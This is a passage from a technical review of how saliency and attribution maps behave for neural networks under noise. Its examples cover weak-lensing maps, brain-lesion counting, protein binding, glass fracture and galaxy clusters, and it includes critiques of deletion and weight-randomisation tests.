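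Katakam designed AGOP-IxG, the method with the lowest shares. It resembles gradient times input, but first filters the gradient with a matrix computed from the gradients of all the training rows. The filter suppresses directions in which those gradients are usually small.

It is unclear whether the filtered map is more faithful to the network. In the two nonlinear tasks, the network classified every training row correctly, including rows whose labels Katakam's added noise had changed. It may have done so by memorising patterns in the irrelevant columns. If so, a map that gives those columns some weight could accurately describe an overfitted network, and the filter could hide the overfitting.

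### Noise on top of the signal

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons to classify handwritten digits, and added Gaussian noise to the signal itself. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the noise had standard deviations from 0 to 0.8. They compared saliency maps, gradient times input and two new methods.

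Without noise, gradient times input gave the crispest map, partly because it gives the black pixels around the digit a score of zero. This map deteriorated as the noise increased. The saliency map was grainy even without noise but stayed fairly stable.

The formulas explain the difference. If a pixel has the value $s+n$ and the gradient there is $g$, gradient times input is

$$(s+n)\,g=sg+ng$$

so the noise appears in the map directly. The gradient of such a network changes only when noise switches some of its neurons on or off.

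Kindermans and colleagues took the stable saliency map as a sign that the network kept using the same pixels. That is plausible, but they judged the maps by eye and did not report how accuracy changed with the noise. A stable map is not evidence of stable accuracy, as the example with the single gap pixel showed.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, replaced visual judgement with scores. Their benchmark, which is also for classification, has images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris. The models must tell T-shapes from L-shapes or, in one version, recognise combinations of the two. Each image in the additive tasks is a weighted sum

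$$x=\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

of the shape $a$ and the background $\eta$, which the researchers first scaled to equal overall strength. The background is white noise (independent for each pixel), smoothly varying noise or a natural photograph.

In the simplest task with white noise, $\alpha$ was 0.03, so the background had about 1,000 times the energy of the shape. The three types of model still classified 88% to 90% of the test images correctly, close to the theoretical limit of about 92% for detecting these patterns in white noise. They could do this because the shape's faint signal is spread over more than 200 pixels.

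Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods. Their scores include the share of total attribution that falls on the shape's pixels and the distance attribution would have to move to match the shape. No method was best throughout, and most did worse on smooth backgrounds than on white noise.

The decline was clearest in the task where the shapes could appear anywhere and in any rotation. There, the fully connected network's accuracy rose from 88.9% with white noise to 99.5% with smooth noise, even though the researchers had reduced $\alpha$ from 0.575 to 0.375. The convolutional network reached 100% on both backgrounds. Smooth noise helps the predictions because a network can use neighbouring pixels to estimate the background underneath the shape and subtract it. Those neighbours are suppressors, and highlighting them lowers a map's score, so the maps looked worse even though the predictions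 were as good or better.

An edge detector, which uses no information about the model, beat nearly all 16 methods in this task on smooth backgrounds, and again in the task with combinations of shapes. So a map that traces the expected object may reflect only the image. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to handle suppressors, did very well when the shapes had fixed positions, but worse when the shapes moved.

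Both this benchmark and Katakam's scored maps only for inputs that the models had classified correctly. This is a sensible way to test whether methods find the signal, but it can't show whether maps look different when the prediction is wrong.

### SmoothGrad on a noisy input

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define their average over the maps of noisy copies as

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+e_k)$$

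where $M$ is the original map and each $e_k$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. They had noticed that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply when an image changes too little for a person to see, and reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful. For an image classifier, a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They inspected 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Adding noise during training also reduced the speckle.

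If the input is itself noisy, SmoothGrad does not remove that noise. Copy number $k$ of an input $s+n$ is

$$s+n+e_k$$

The added noise $e_k$ differs between copies and averages out, but the original noise $n$ is the same in all of them. For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ for every copy, so SmoothGrad doesn't change it. If SmoothGrad is applied to gradient times input, it gives $w(s+n)$ on average, which still contains all of the original noise.

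Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the network's average prediction over noisy copies of the input. For a nonlinear network, this smoothed model is a different function from the network itself. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the smoothed model's gradient. For example, if a pixel's gradient is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. The absolute version can therefore highlight a pixel that has no consistent effect.

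Smoothing can also weaken a real link between a map and the error. In the earlier example with a target of −1 or 1 and a noise variance of 1, the gradient equalled the expected squared error, which was 1 at an input of 0 and 0.07 at an input of 2. When SmoothGrad adds noise with a variance of 1 to these inputs, it gives about 0.61 and 0.19. The less reliable prediction still has the larger value, but the ratio falls from 14 to about 3.

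SmoothGrad has had mixed results in tests. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), it scored 0.79 at locating objects, compared with 0.56 for the plain gradient. But in the sea surface temperature benchmark, a regression task, its maps had almost no correlation with the true contributions, and neither did the plain gradient's. SmoothGrad's averaging makes the estimate more stable, but it is still an estimate of sensitivity rather than contribution.

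*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that added noise can also push pixels beyond the valid range, for example to values brighter than white, where the network's behaviour has little to do with real images. The paper estimates that up to about 12.6% of SmoothGrad's sampling falls outside the range, which adds noise to the map.

SmoothGrad can even give higher values to noise than to signal in a regression network. Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025), in *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, simulated electrical signals from particle detectors, with up to four pulses in Gaussian noise. Three versions of a network predicted when each pulse arrived and how high it was. For two of them, SmoothGrad's values were lower during the pulses than in the stretches of pure noise.

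These two networks also produced noisy outputs along the whole signal, so the high values outside the pulses may partly reflect the networks' actual behavior. The third network, which could output only zero or positive values, output zero away from the pulses, and its SmoothGrad map was higher during them. Dimitrova and colleagues computed gradients of the training error instead of the output. These maps are harder to interpret because they depend on the size of the network's error as well as its sensitivity. Blanking out parts of the signal gave clearer results. For all three networks, the error increased most when the start or peak of a pulse was blanked out.

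### A regression network for maps of dark matter

Weak gravitational lensing offers a more realistic case with known noise. The gravity of matter between Earth and distant galaxies bends the galaxies' light and slightly distorts their images. Astronomers can use many of these distortions to calculate a map of the convergence, $\kappa$, which shows how much matter lies in each direction. Convergence is positive where there is more matter than average, as in clusters of galaxies, and negative where there is less, as in the large empty regions called voids. The main source of noise, called shape noise, is that galaxies aren't perfectly round to begin with, so their natural shapes mix with the distortion.

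In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (2020), Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues used a convolutional network to estimate two numbers from such a map, the average density of matter in the universe ($\Omega_m$) and how strongly matter clumps together ($\sigma_8$). They simulated 512 maps of 512 by 512 pixels for each of 101 combinations of the two numbers. They trained one version of the network on clean maps and another on maps with a realistic amount of shape noise.

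The researchers smoothed all the maps slightly, which removes much of the noise. The ranges they report imply that the clean maps have a standard deviation of about 0.012 and the noisy ones about 0.019. The remaining noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.015, and the SNR for a single pixel is about 0.65.

To test whether the network was useful, they compared it with five standard statistics: the power spectrum (the strength of the fluctuations at each scale), the number of peaks, and three measures of the shape of regions above a threshold. Astronomers use such statistics to calculate a contour around the pairs of $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ values that fit the data. A smaller contour means a more precise estimate.

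Adding the network's outputs to all five statistics shrank the area inside the contours by 19% for clean maps and by 18% to 22% for noisy ones. The outputs therefore contained information that the five statistics did not, even under noise. Noise also weakened the five statistics used for comparison, so the similar percentages do not show that it was harmless.

### Choosing among seven saliency methods

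Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues first applied seven methods to the same network and got very different maps. Guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly highlighted areas with a lot of matter. The plain gradient and gradient times input gave those areas relatively low values, and their brightest spots lay near places with little matter. The network could therefore appear to use clusters or voids, depending on the method.

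To choose, the researchers replaced all the network's learned weights with random ones and computed the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't reflect anything the network has learned. The correlations between the maps before and after were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.002 |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 |
| LRP, version close to gradient times input | −0.011 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.152 |
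| LRP, version that separates positive and negative parts | 0.463 |
| Deconvolution network | −0.731 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.882 |

They kept only the plain gradient and gradient times input, for which the correlation was not significantly different from zero. This criterion needlessly excluded the version of LRP with a correlation of −0.011, whose maps looked almost the same as those from gradient times input. With so many pixels, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant.

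The test gives good reason to reject deep Taylor decomposition here. Its map would look convincing because it closely followed the visible structure of the input, but it did almost the same for a network that had learned nothing. Passing the test is weaker evidence in favor of a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses its input.

### What noise did to the maps

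The researchers then measured how much attribution fell on pixels with different values of $\kappa$. Let $M_{i,1}$ and $M_{i,2}$ be the values at pixel $i$ in the saliency maps for $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. The share of attribution in a range $B$ of convergence values is

$$A(B)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,\kappa_i\in B}\big(M_{i,1}^2+M_{i,2}^2\big)}{\sum_{i}\big(M_{i,1}^2+M_{i,2}^2\big)}$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. It also gives extra weight to large values, so one pixel with a gradient of 3 counts as much as nine pixels with a gradient of 1. The results were as follows, with $\sigma_\kappa$ for the standard deviation of the map:

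| Maps | Method | Share where $\kappa<0$ | Share where $\kappa>3\sigma_\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gradient | 86% | not reported |
| Clean | Gradient times input | 83% | not reported |
| Noisy | Gradient | 13% | 36% |
| Noisy | Gradient times input | 2% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 69% to 86% for the noise-free maps. Most of the attribution in those maps was in regions with less matter than average, but it moved to the densest spots when noise was added.

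Some of the 68% comes from the method itself. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by $\kappa$, so after squaring, a pixel at three standard deviations counts nine times as much as one at one standard deviation with the same gradient. If pixel values followed a bell curve and all gradients were equal, pixels above three standard deviations would account for 0.1% of the total squared gradient and 1.5% of the total squared product. Lensing maps have more very dense pixels than a bell curve would have. Even so, the plain gradient's 36% is far more than these few pixels would contribute if the network were equally sensitive everywhere.

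The shift also makes sense physically. A pixel three standard deviations above the average of a noisy map is nearly four standard deviations of the noise above it. In an area of average density, noise alone would push only about one pixel in 17,000 that high, so nearly all such pixels in a cluster-rich map reflect real matter. A pixel one standard deviation below average is much less informative, because noise alone often produces such a value. Voids are especially easy to lose in the noise because their density can't fall below zero, whereas a cluster can have many times the average density.

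Another comparison, made without saliency maps, suggests the same conclusion. Under noise, the network's outputs correlated more strongly with the number of high peaks and other statistics of dense regions, although the correlations stayed below 0.4.

For the clean maps, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) provides some support. Its network builds its prediction of the same two numbers from groups of pixels, and many voids contributed fully to the prediction, while most clusters contributed only in part.

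The lensing study is a good example of attribution responding to noise as it should, but the researchers showed this only for averages over thousands of simulated maps. They did not compare the attribution in individual maps with the errors of the corresponding estimates, so we can't tell from the study whether an estimate is better when more of its attribution lies on clusters.

### A classifier that highlights voids made of noise

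Golshan and Bayer (2024), in *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, reached a different result with similar data. They trained a classifier to tell whether a simulated universe contained massless neutrinos or neutrinos with a total mass of 0.1 electronvolts. Neutrinos are light particles that slightly reduce the clumping of matter. Training a regression network would have required simulations with many different neutrino masses, which were not available.

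They used integrated gradients, took the logarithm of each pixel's absolute score and averaged it over pixels with similar convergence. Without noise, scores were highest in the densest and emptiest regions, and slightly higher in the densest. With strong noise, the pattern remained and became more symmetrical. A reader would conclude that the classifier still used voids and clusters about equally.

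But Golshan and Bayer had defined these voids and clusters using the noisy map. Because they had added the noise themselves, they could sort the same pixels by their original values, and when they did, most of the pattern disappeared. Many pixels that looked like deep voids were ordinary places where the noise happened to be strongly negative.

A simple calculation shows why the sorting matters so much. Suppose each pixel is the sum of a true value with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 4, and its attribution equals the square of its noisy value. The average attribution is then:

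| Pixels | Sorted by noisy value | Sorted by true value |
|---|---|---|
| At the average | 0 | 4 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 20 | 8 |

Attribution rises from 0 to 20 when pixels are sorted by noisy value, but only doubles when they are sorted by true value. This is because the noise gives even a pixel with a true value of 0 an average attribution of 4. A pixel two standard deviations below average in the noisy map has a value of about −4.5, but its expected true value is only about −0.9.

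Golshan and Bayer concluded that the classifier gives extreme pixels as much weight as before, and that much of this weight now falls on noise. The noise affects voids more than clusters because the true values of voids are closer to zero. The classifier's accuracy also fell as the noise increased. To an astronomer with only the noisy map, the heatmap would still look right because it would highlight what appear to be voids and clusters.

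However, the map may exaggerate how much the classifier relies on extreme pixels. A network that averages all the pixels in a region, which is a good way to reduce noise, is equally sensitive to every pixel. But integrated gradients also depend on a pixel's distance from the reference, so with a reference of zero, the scores are largest where the noise is most extreme in either direction. This would produce the same symmetrical pattern even though the network does not single out apparent voids. A plot of the plain gradient, which Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues included, would help to distinguish these explanations.

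The maps also varied between networks. Golshan and Bayer tried 200 training configurations and compared maps from the best three at a low noise level. For the same input, some maps highlighted dense regions and others highlighted empty ones.

A further experiment suggests a reason. The researchers rescaled the maps so that both classes had the same average power spectrum and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, in almost all conditions. Most of the usable information was therefore in the power spectrum, which measures the overall strength of fluctuations at different scales. The power spectrum describes the whole map, and a network may be able to estimate it equally well from clusters or from voids. If so, a heatmap shows which regions a particular network used, although the same information was available in many others.

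### Why the two lensing studies may differ

Golshan and Bayer suggest that different regions matter for neutrino mass than for $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. This may be only part of the explanation. In *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) trained regression networks to estimate $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ from simulated maps of matter without observational noise. Using integrated gradients, they found high scores in both deep voids and clusters, much as Golshan and Bayer had for neutrinos. Lahiry and colleagues' maps showed matter directly instead of its lensing effect, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the preference for voids in the clean lensing maps may depend on the explanation method or the data as well as on the target.

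The two lensing studies also summarise attribution differently. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues added up the squares of the scores, so a few very high scores can dominate the total, and regions that cover more of the sky count for more. Golshan and Bayer averaged the logarithms of the scores per pixel, which removes the effect of area and compresses large differences. For pixels with scores of 100 and 1, the squares differ by a factor of 10,000, but the base-10 logarithms are 2 and 0. A strong concentration on the densest pixels would therefore stand out in the first summary but could be barely visible in the second.

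The noise was not comparable either. Golshan and Bayer's strong noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about seven times that of the noise left in the other study's maps after smoothing. They added it after filtering out fine detail, so the classifier had to do any smoothing itself. Under these conditions, a single pixel's value contains little information about the matter there, so sorting pixels by value is a poor way to describe what the network uses, even if the map is faithful. Their simulated galaxies were also farther away, which makes the lensing signal stronger.

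Finally, differences between networks could account for some of the disagreement. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues analysed one trained network for clean maps and one for noisy maps. Golshan and Bayer found that equally accurate networks can give different maps, so some of the shift from voids to clusters could come from the particular networks rather than the noise. Training several networks at each noise level and applying both summaries to all of them would settle this.

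Retraining on incomplete data can show more directly where the information is. Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025) did this for a regression network with noisy lensing maps in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, to avoid explaining a network after training. They concluded that the network relied both on the kind of information the power spectrum captures and on other information. Lahiry and colleagues replaced pixels above or below certain densities with random values, trained new networks on the altered maps, and found that even aggressive cuts hardly reduced the precision of the estimates. The regions an activation map highlights can therefore be important to one network without being necessary for an accurate prediction.

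## Tests against known locations, deletion and rival models

Retraining shows where information is available, but not whether a map of the original network is right. For some inputs, an expert or an experiment has recorded where the relevant things are, so researchers can check whether a map highlights those locations.

### Finding lesions with a network that only counts them

In *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019), Dubost, Adams and colleagues ran such a test on brain scans. They looked for enlarged perivascular spaces, fluid-filled gaps around small blood vessels that appear as tiny bright spots on one type of MRI scan. An expert had marked the centre of each enlarged space with a dot in 2,202 scans, each from a different person. The networks were not given the dots. They received one brain region at a time and learned to output the number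 of enlarged spaces in it. The researchers used 1,202 scans for training and validation and the other 1,000 for testing.

The researchers compared six kinds of map. The gradient, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU) all came from the same trained network. The other three each required a separate network. GP-Unet, their proposed method, produces a RAM but restores its feature maps to the full size of the scan before pooling, so that small lesions don't disappear. The other two were an earlier version of GP-Unet and gated attention, which learns to mask irrelevant parts of the feature maps. As a control, the researchers used the raw brightness of the scan as a map.

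Each local peak in a map counted as a candidate lesion, starting with the highest. A candidate was correct if it lay within 6 voxels (3D pixels) of a dot, about 3 millimetres, with each dot matched only once. Accepting more candidates finds more lesions but also adds false detections. The scores below give the average percentage of marked lesions found as the number of false detections per scan rises from 0 to 15:

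| Map | Midbrain | Hippocampi | Basal ganglia | Centrum semiovale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 89.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 48.1 | 74.1 |
| GP-Unet | 81.5 | 85.8 | 69.6 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 79.8 | 80.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| Gated attention | 72.7 | 80.2 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 66.0 |
| Gradient | 84.5 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 31.9 | 65.4 |
| Earlier GP-Unet | 73.4 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 |
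| Raw brightness | 87.1 | 8.3 | 61.7 | 4.7 | 40.5 |

In the midbrain, the control, raw brightness, beat every map except guided backpropagation because the researchers had masked out the bright fluid around this region, leaving almost nothing bright except lesions. A map could therefore score well by following brightness, whatever the network had learned. In the hippocampi, other bright structures surround the lesions, and raw brightness scored only 8.3. Map scores above 80 there are much better evidence that the maps reflect something the network learned from the counts.

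Many apparent failures were gaps in the expert's marking. In a separate set of 40 scans, 68% of GP-Unet's false detections in the centrum semiovale, a region of white matter, were in fact perivascular spaces, although 29% were only slightly enlarged. The expert also marked these 40 scans twice, two weeks apart, and the best maps agreed with her marks almost as well as her two sets of marks agreed with each other.

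The methods ranked differently on different tasks. The researchers also trained networks to count how often a given digit appeared in a grid of 35 handwritten digits. The earlier GP-Unet located the digits almost perfectly, with an average score of 99.3, but it was the worst of the six methods on brain scans. Guided backpropagation came fourth on digits and first on brain scans. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method on a convenient test problem will also be the best on the real data.

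Counting may also be an unusually favourable task for maps. Networks trained to count the digits generally had better maps than networks trained only to detect whether the digit was present. The detection networks tended to highlight the most obvious example, since one is enough to establish presence, while counting requires finding them all. Age and disease severity are not sums of separate objects, so a network may be able to estimate them without using every relevant region.

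The study also shows that the quality of a map is only loosely tied to the quality of a prediction. The gradient, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM explained the same network, so the counts were the same for all three. When the researchers accepted as many peaks as the network had counted, the maps found 36%, 64% and 66% of the marked lesions in the hippocampi, respectively. A user who saw only the gradient map might therefore distrust a count that a user of Grad-CAM would accept.

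A count can also be right when the locations are wrong. If a scan has ten lesions and the map shows five of them plus five other spots, the count is still ten. In the centrum semiovale, Grad-CAM missed 47% of the marked lesions. Its missed lesions and false detections both averaged 5.63 per scan, so the network's average count must have equalled the expert's.

### Binding sites in proteins

Monteiro and colleagues checked their maps against the positions where a drug is known to touch a protein. Their network explained about 79% of the variance in binding strength in the test data. They tested the maps on 32 drug–protein pairs that also occurred in their main dataset, with an average of 16 known binding positions per pair, and on 266 other pairs, with an average of 12.

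A binding position counted as found if the map had at least one value above zero within a given distance along the protein's sequence:

| Distance | 32 pairs from the main dataset | 266 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact position) | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 46.3% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 66.9% |

The researchers took the steep rise at short distances as a sign that the network draws on the immediate surroundings of the binding positions. But values scattered at random would produce a steep rise too. If each position has a probability $q$ of a positive value, a window of $L$ positions contains at least one with probability

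$$1-(1-q)^L$$

With $q=0.207$, this gives 50% for a position and its two neighbours and 69% for a window of five. The observed figures of 46% and 53% are lower, partly because the researchers shortened windows that would have overlapped. The rise is not evidence that the map concentrates on binding positions.

Two more informative results show that the maps favour binding positions only moderately. First, 21% of binding positions had a positive value, compared with 11% to 13% of the positions in the 32 pairs that evolution has conserved, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "conserved". Second, the positive values near binding positions were somewhat larger than elsewhere. For example, the top 10% of a map's positive values included roughly 20% of those near binding positions.

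A network can predict binding strength without locating the binding site. The main dataset contained all 29,187 combinations of 423 proteins and 69 drugs, and the researchers split it into training and test sets by combination, so each test protein had almost certainly appeared in the training data with other drugs. The network could have learned to identify a protein from any distinctive stretch of its sequence and base its predictions on how strongly that protein tends to bind. This would work well on the test data but poorly on a new protein.

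### Where a sheet of glass breaks

In *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022) had a more exact known location to test against. They simulated sheets of glass two layers of molecules thick, stretched each one until the first atomic bond broke, and recorded where it broke. They trained a network to predict, from only an image of the unstretched sheet, how far the sheet would stretch before breaking. They then compared the peak of the Grad-CAM map with the location of the first break, using absolute values and averaging the maps over 64 shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

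For sheets that broke early, the map's peak was usually close to the break, although the network had not been given any break locations. For sheets that stretched further, the maps were more spread out and the peak was often far from the break. This makes physical sense, because a sheet with one serious weakness breaks there, and that weakness also determines how far it can stretch. In a sheet without an obvious weak spot, the breaking point depends on the whole structure.

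Font-Clos and colleagues noticed that predictions were less accurate when the maps were spread out. But spread-out maps occurred mainly when the predicted stretch was large, so the predicted value alone might have been enough to identify the less accurate predictions.

The break could be located better without a map, by sliding a window along sheets four times as long as those in training and predicting the breaking point of each section. The quarter of the sheet with the lowest predictions contained the break in close to 75% of cases, against 25% for a random quarter. This shows that the network's predictions contain information about location.

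Another of their experiments shows that the choice of layer can change what a map appears to show. They trained a network to estimate how disordered a sheet was and compared its maps with the positions of structural defects. The correlation was positive for maps with grids of 32 by 32 and 4 by 4, but negative for 8 by 8 and 16 by 16. The main text shows the finest maps, which had the best correlation. A reader who saw only the maps from the two intermediate layers would have concluded that the network relied on areas away from the defects.

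### Comparing a network with a simple estimator

When nobody knows exactly which pixels should matter, researchers can compare the network with a simpler model whose correct map they can calculate. Ho, Soltis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarks and Explanations for Deep Learning Estimates of X-ray Galaxy Cluster Masses* for galaxy clusters, whose hot gas emits X-rays. They simulated telescope images of 3,285 clusters and trained a network to estimate each cluster's mass. Its estimates scattered around the true masses by 17.8%, compared with 40% for estimates based on the total number of X-ray photons.

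The simple estimator adds up the photons $n_{ij}$ in all pixels to get $N$ and computes

$$\log_{10}M=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log_{10}N+\text{constant}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fitted slope. The network's input is not the photon count itself but $x_{ij}=\log_{10}(n_{ij}+1)$, so the saliency has to use the same scale. By the chain rule, it is

$$\frac{\partial\log_{10}M}{\partial x_{ij}}=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{\alpha N}$$

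The simple estimator gives every photon equal weight, so the brightest pixels dominate. A pixel with 99 photons has 100 times the saliency of an empty one.

The network's saliency was about the same as the simple estimator's at a standard radius that marks the main body of a cluster. Closer to the centre, the simple estimator's saliency rose steeply while the network's stayed level, until the two differed by a factor of about 10. Cluster cores are bright, but their complicated physics makes them a poor guide to the total mass, so giving their photons less weight is sensible.

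Ho and colleagues also examined active galactic nuclei, bright sources that are powered by black holes and contaminate the images. Pixels dominated by these sources had on average more than 13 times as many photons as pixels dominated by the cluster's gas, and the simple estimator would give them correspondingly more saliency. In the network, however, their median saliency was about half that of the gas pixels. The spread was wide, so this does not hold for every image.

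This comparison is more informative than checking whether a map looks right, because it shows how a network differs from a familiar method. It does not prove that giving less weight to the cores made the network more accurate. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the cores and see how much the simple estimator improved.

They reported that a network with separate images for three energy ranges halved the saliency of the contaminated pixels relative to the gas, but their medians imply that this ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.72. This network did have a smaller scatter (16.2%), but the saliency maps do not support their explanation that it was better at ignoring contamination.

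### What averaging hides

Delgado, Ntampaka and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Triaxiality of Massive Clusters from 2D Observables in MillenniumTNG*, trained a network to estimate the three-dimensional shape of simulated galaxy clusters. The network used data on the individual galaxies and four images of each cluster, three in X-rays and one showing the gas's effect on background radiation. Its estimates explained 85% of the variance in the length of the longest axis and 65% of the variance in the length of the shortest.

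The researchers grouped the test clusters by mass and averaged the saliency maps in each group. The averages were dark in the centre and brighter further out, much like the pattern Ho and colleagues had found. If each map is a shared pattern plus independent speckle, averaging $N$ maps keeps the pattern and shrinks the speckle by a factor of $\sqrt N$, which makes the pattern easier to see. The group of the lightest clusters had 238 members, which reduces speckle by a factor of about 15. The group of the heaviest had only 17, which reduces it by a factor of about 4.

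But averaging can also create a pattern that no single map contains. The clusters pointed in random directions. If the network relied on the two ends of each cluster's long axis, which would be a good way to estimate its shape, each map would have two bright spots. The average over all directions would be a ring, which would hide the feature that mattered for the prediction.

An average also gives little information about unusual cases. If the network attended to the cluster in 235 images and to the edge of the image in the other three, the average would change by about 1%, even though a user would most want to find those three predictions.

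The maps of individual clusters looked much less orderly. Delgado and colleagues marked the pixels that reached at least a tenth of the maximum in all four images, and many clusters had few or none. They concluded that each type of image contributes different information. But speckle would also produce this result. If 30% of the pixels in each of four unrelated maps passed the threshold by chance, only 0.8% would pass it in all four.

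Retraining the network without one input or group of inputs at a time gives more reason for doubt. Every retrained version performed within about 15% of the full network when estimating the three axes, and performance fell most when the researchers removed all four images together. No single image was therefore essential, although each may still have contributed.

### What a match with a known location proves

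A match with a known location bears differently on each of the three steps from a map to a trustworthy prediction.

A match with a known location supports the claim that a map is faithful only if an unfaithful map would probably have missed that location. The match in the hippocampi is informative because a map that only followed brightness would have missed them, but such a map would have matched in the midbrain too. A mismatch is also ambiguous. The maps for the network that predicts drug binding could have been perfectly faithful and still missed most binding sites if the network recognised proteins in another way.

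A match between the activation map and the signal's known location is good evidence that the model uses the signal, if there are separate reasons to trust the map. Even then, the match only shows which part of the input the network responds to, and the network may be responding to noise there.

A match between a map and the known location proves nothing by itself about the accuracy of a single prediction. The lesion maps differed greatly in quality even though the counts were identical, and in the earlier example with one noisy gap pixel, the match was perfect but the estimate was nearly useless.

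### Deleting the highlighted region

Researchers test faithfulness more directly by altering the input. In a deletion test, they replace the most highlighted pixels with a neutral value, run the network again and compare the change in output with the change from deleting random pixels. If the map is faithful, deleting the highlighted pixels should change the output more.

For a classifier, the expected result is simple, because removing evidence for "dog" should lower the score for "dog". A regression output can move either way. In the earlier example with two corners, the top left contributed 4 and the bottom right −2, for a prediction of 2. The results of deleting them are:

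| Deleted | New prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | −2 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 4 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

Deleting both corners changes the prediction less than deleting the top left alone. If we assumed that larger deletions have larger effects, we would wrongly count this result against the map. It is better to test the map by comparing signed changes. The signed map implies changes of −4 for the top left, +2 for the other corner and −2 for both, which match the observed changes. A map of absolute values cannot pass this test because it does not show the direction of a change.

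Some researchers instead measure how much a deletion raises the network's error, but this doesn't reliably show whether the network used the deleted region. If the true value in this example is 4, deleting the bottom right corner makes the prediction perfect, so the error falls even though the network clearly used that corner.

The choice of what replaces a deleted region also causes problems. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, note that removing or changing features can take the input outside the range of the training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. For example, a network trained on brain scans has never seen one with a black square in it, and may treat the square's edges as structures.

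A regression network also predicts a value for a blank image. Suppose a network that estimates age returns 50 for a blank scan. Deleting everything from a scan would then lower a prediction of 80 by 30 years but leave a prediction of 50 unchanged. The map for the second scan would look worse in a test that measures the total change, even if both maps were equally faithful. Researchers should therefore report the prediction for the blank input and try several replacements for the deleted regions to see whether the result depends on which one they use.

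Replacing parts of an image with content from other images avoids blank areas. One of the methods Cedro and Chlebus used divides each image into 196 square patches and exchanges patches in the same position between images. Each patch is realistic, but it may not fit its surroundings. The glass study's sliding window alters the input even less, since each section is a plausible sheet of glass, but it works only when the network can make a meaningful prediction for part of an input.

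The size of the deleted area matters too. Dubost and colleagues tried a method that covers random parts of the scan with smooth masks and builds a map from the resulting changes in the output. They tested a range of mask sizes but could not get useful maps for lesions this small.

Retraining a network on images with the region removed solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But the new network can learn to use other evidence, as in the cluster-shape study, so retraining tests whether the region is necessary for a good prediction. Deleting the region without retraining tests whether a particular network depends on it. A faithful map should agree with the deletion test but need not agree with the retraining test.

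### Randomising the network

Another check alters the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps change when a network is trained on random labels. According to Dubost and colleagues, the guided backpropagation maps were much the same as those from networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM did better. The finding suggested that some popular maps mainly trace conspicuous objects in the image. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues later used a related test, replacing the learned weights with random ones, to choose between saliency methods for their lensing network.

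Guided backpropagation did badly in the 2018 tests but had the best average score for finding lesions in the brain scans. It did best in the midbrain and basal ganglia, where raw brightness also worked fairly well, so part of its success may come from following bright objects. Brightness cannot explain all of it, since guided backpropagation scored 83.3 in the hippocampi, where brightness failed. Repeating the lesion test with a network trained on shuffled counts would show how much of the score depends on what the network learned.

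Cedro and Chlebus found a similar separation in image classifiers. Networks first trained on other large image collections usually predicted better, and their maps depended more strongly on the learned weights but did not consistently match the expert outlines better. A map can be sensitive to the weights without agreeing with a known location, and vice versa.

As in the lensing study, passing the test is only weak evidence for a map, because even a program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass.

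A faithful map can also fail the randomisation test. The simple photon estimator has the saliency $(n_{ij}+1)/(\alpha N)$, in which the fitted slope $\alpha$ only affects the scale. The form of the estimator determines which pixels matter, so replacing $\alpha$ with a random positive number would leave the rescaled map unchanged, even though the map is correct in both cases. Something similar can happen in a regression network whose design largely determines which pixels it uses, so a map that survives randomisation is suspect but should not be rejected automatically.

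### Models that predict equally well

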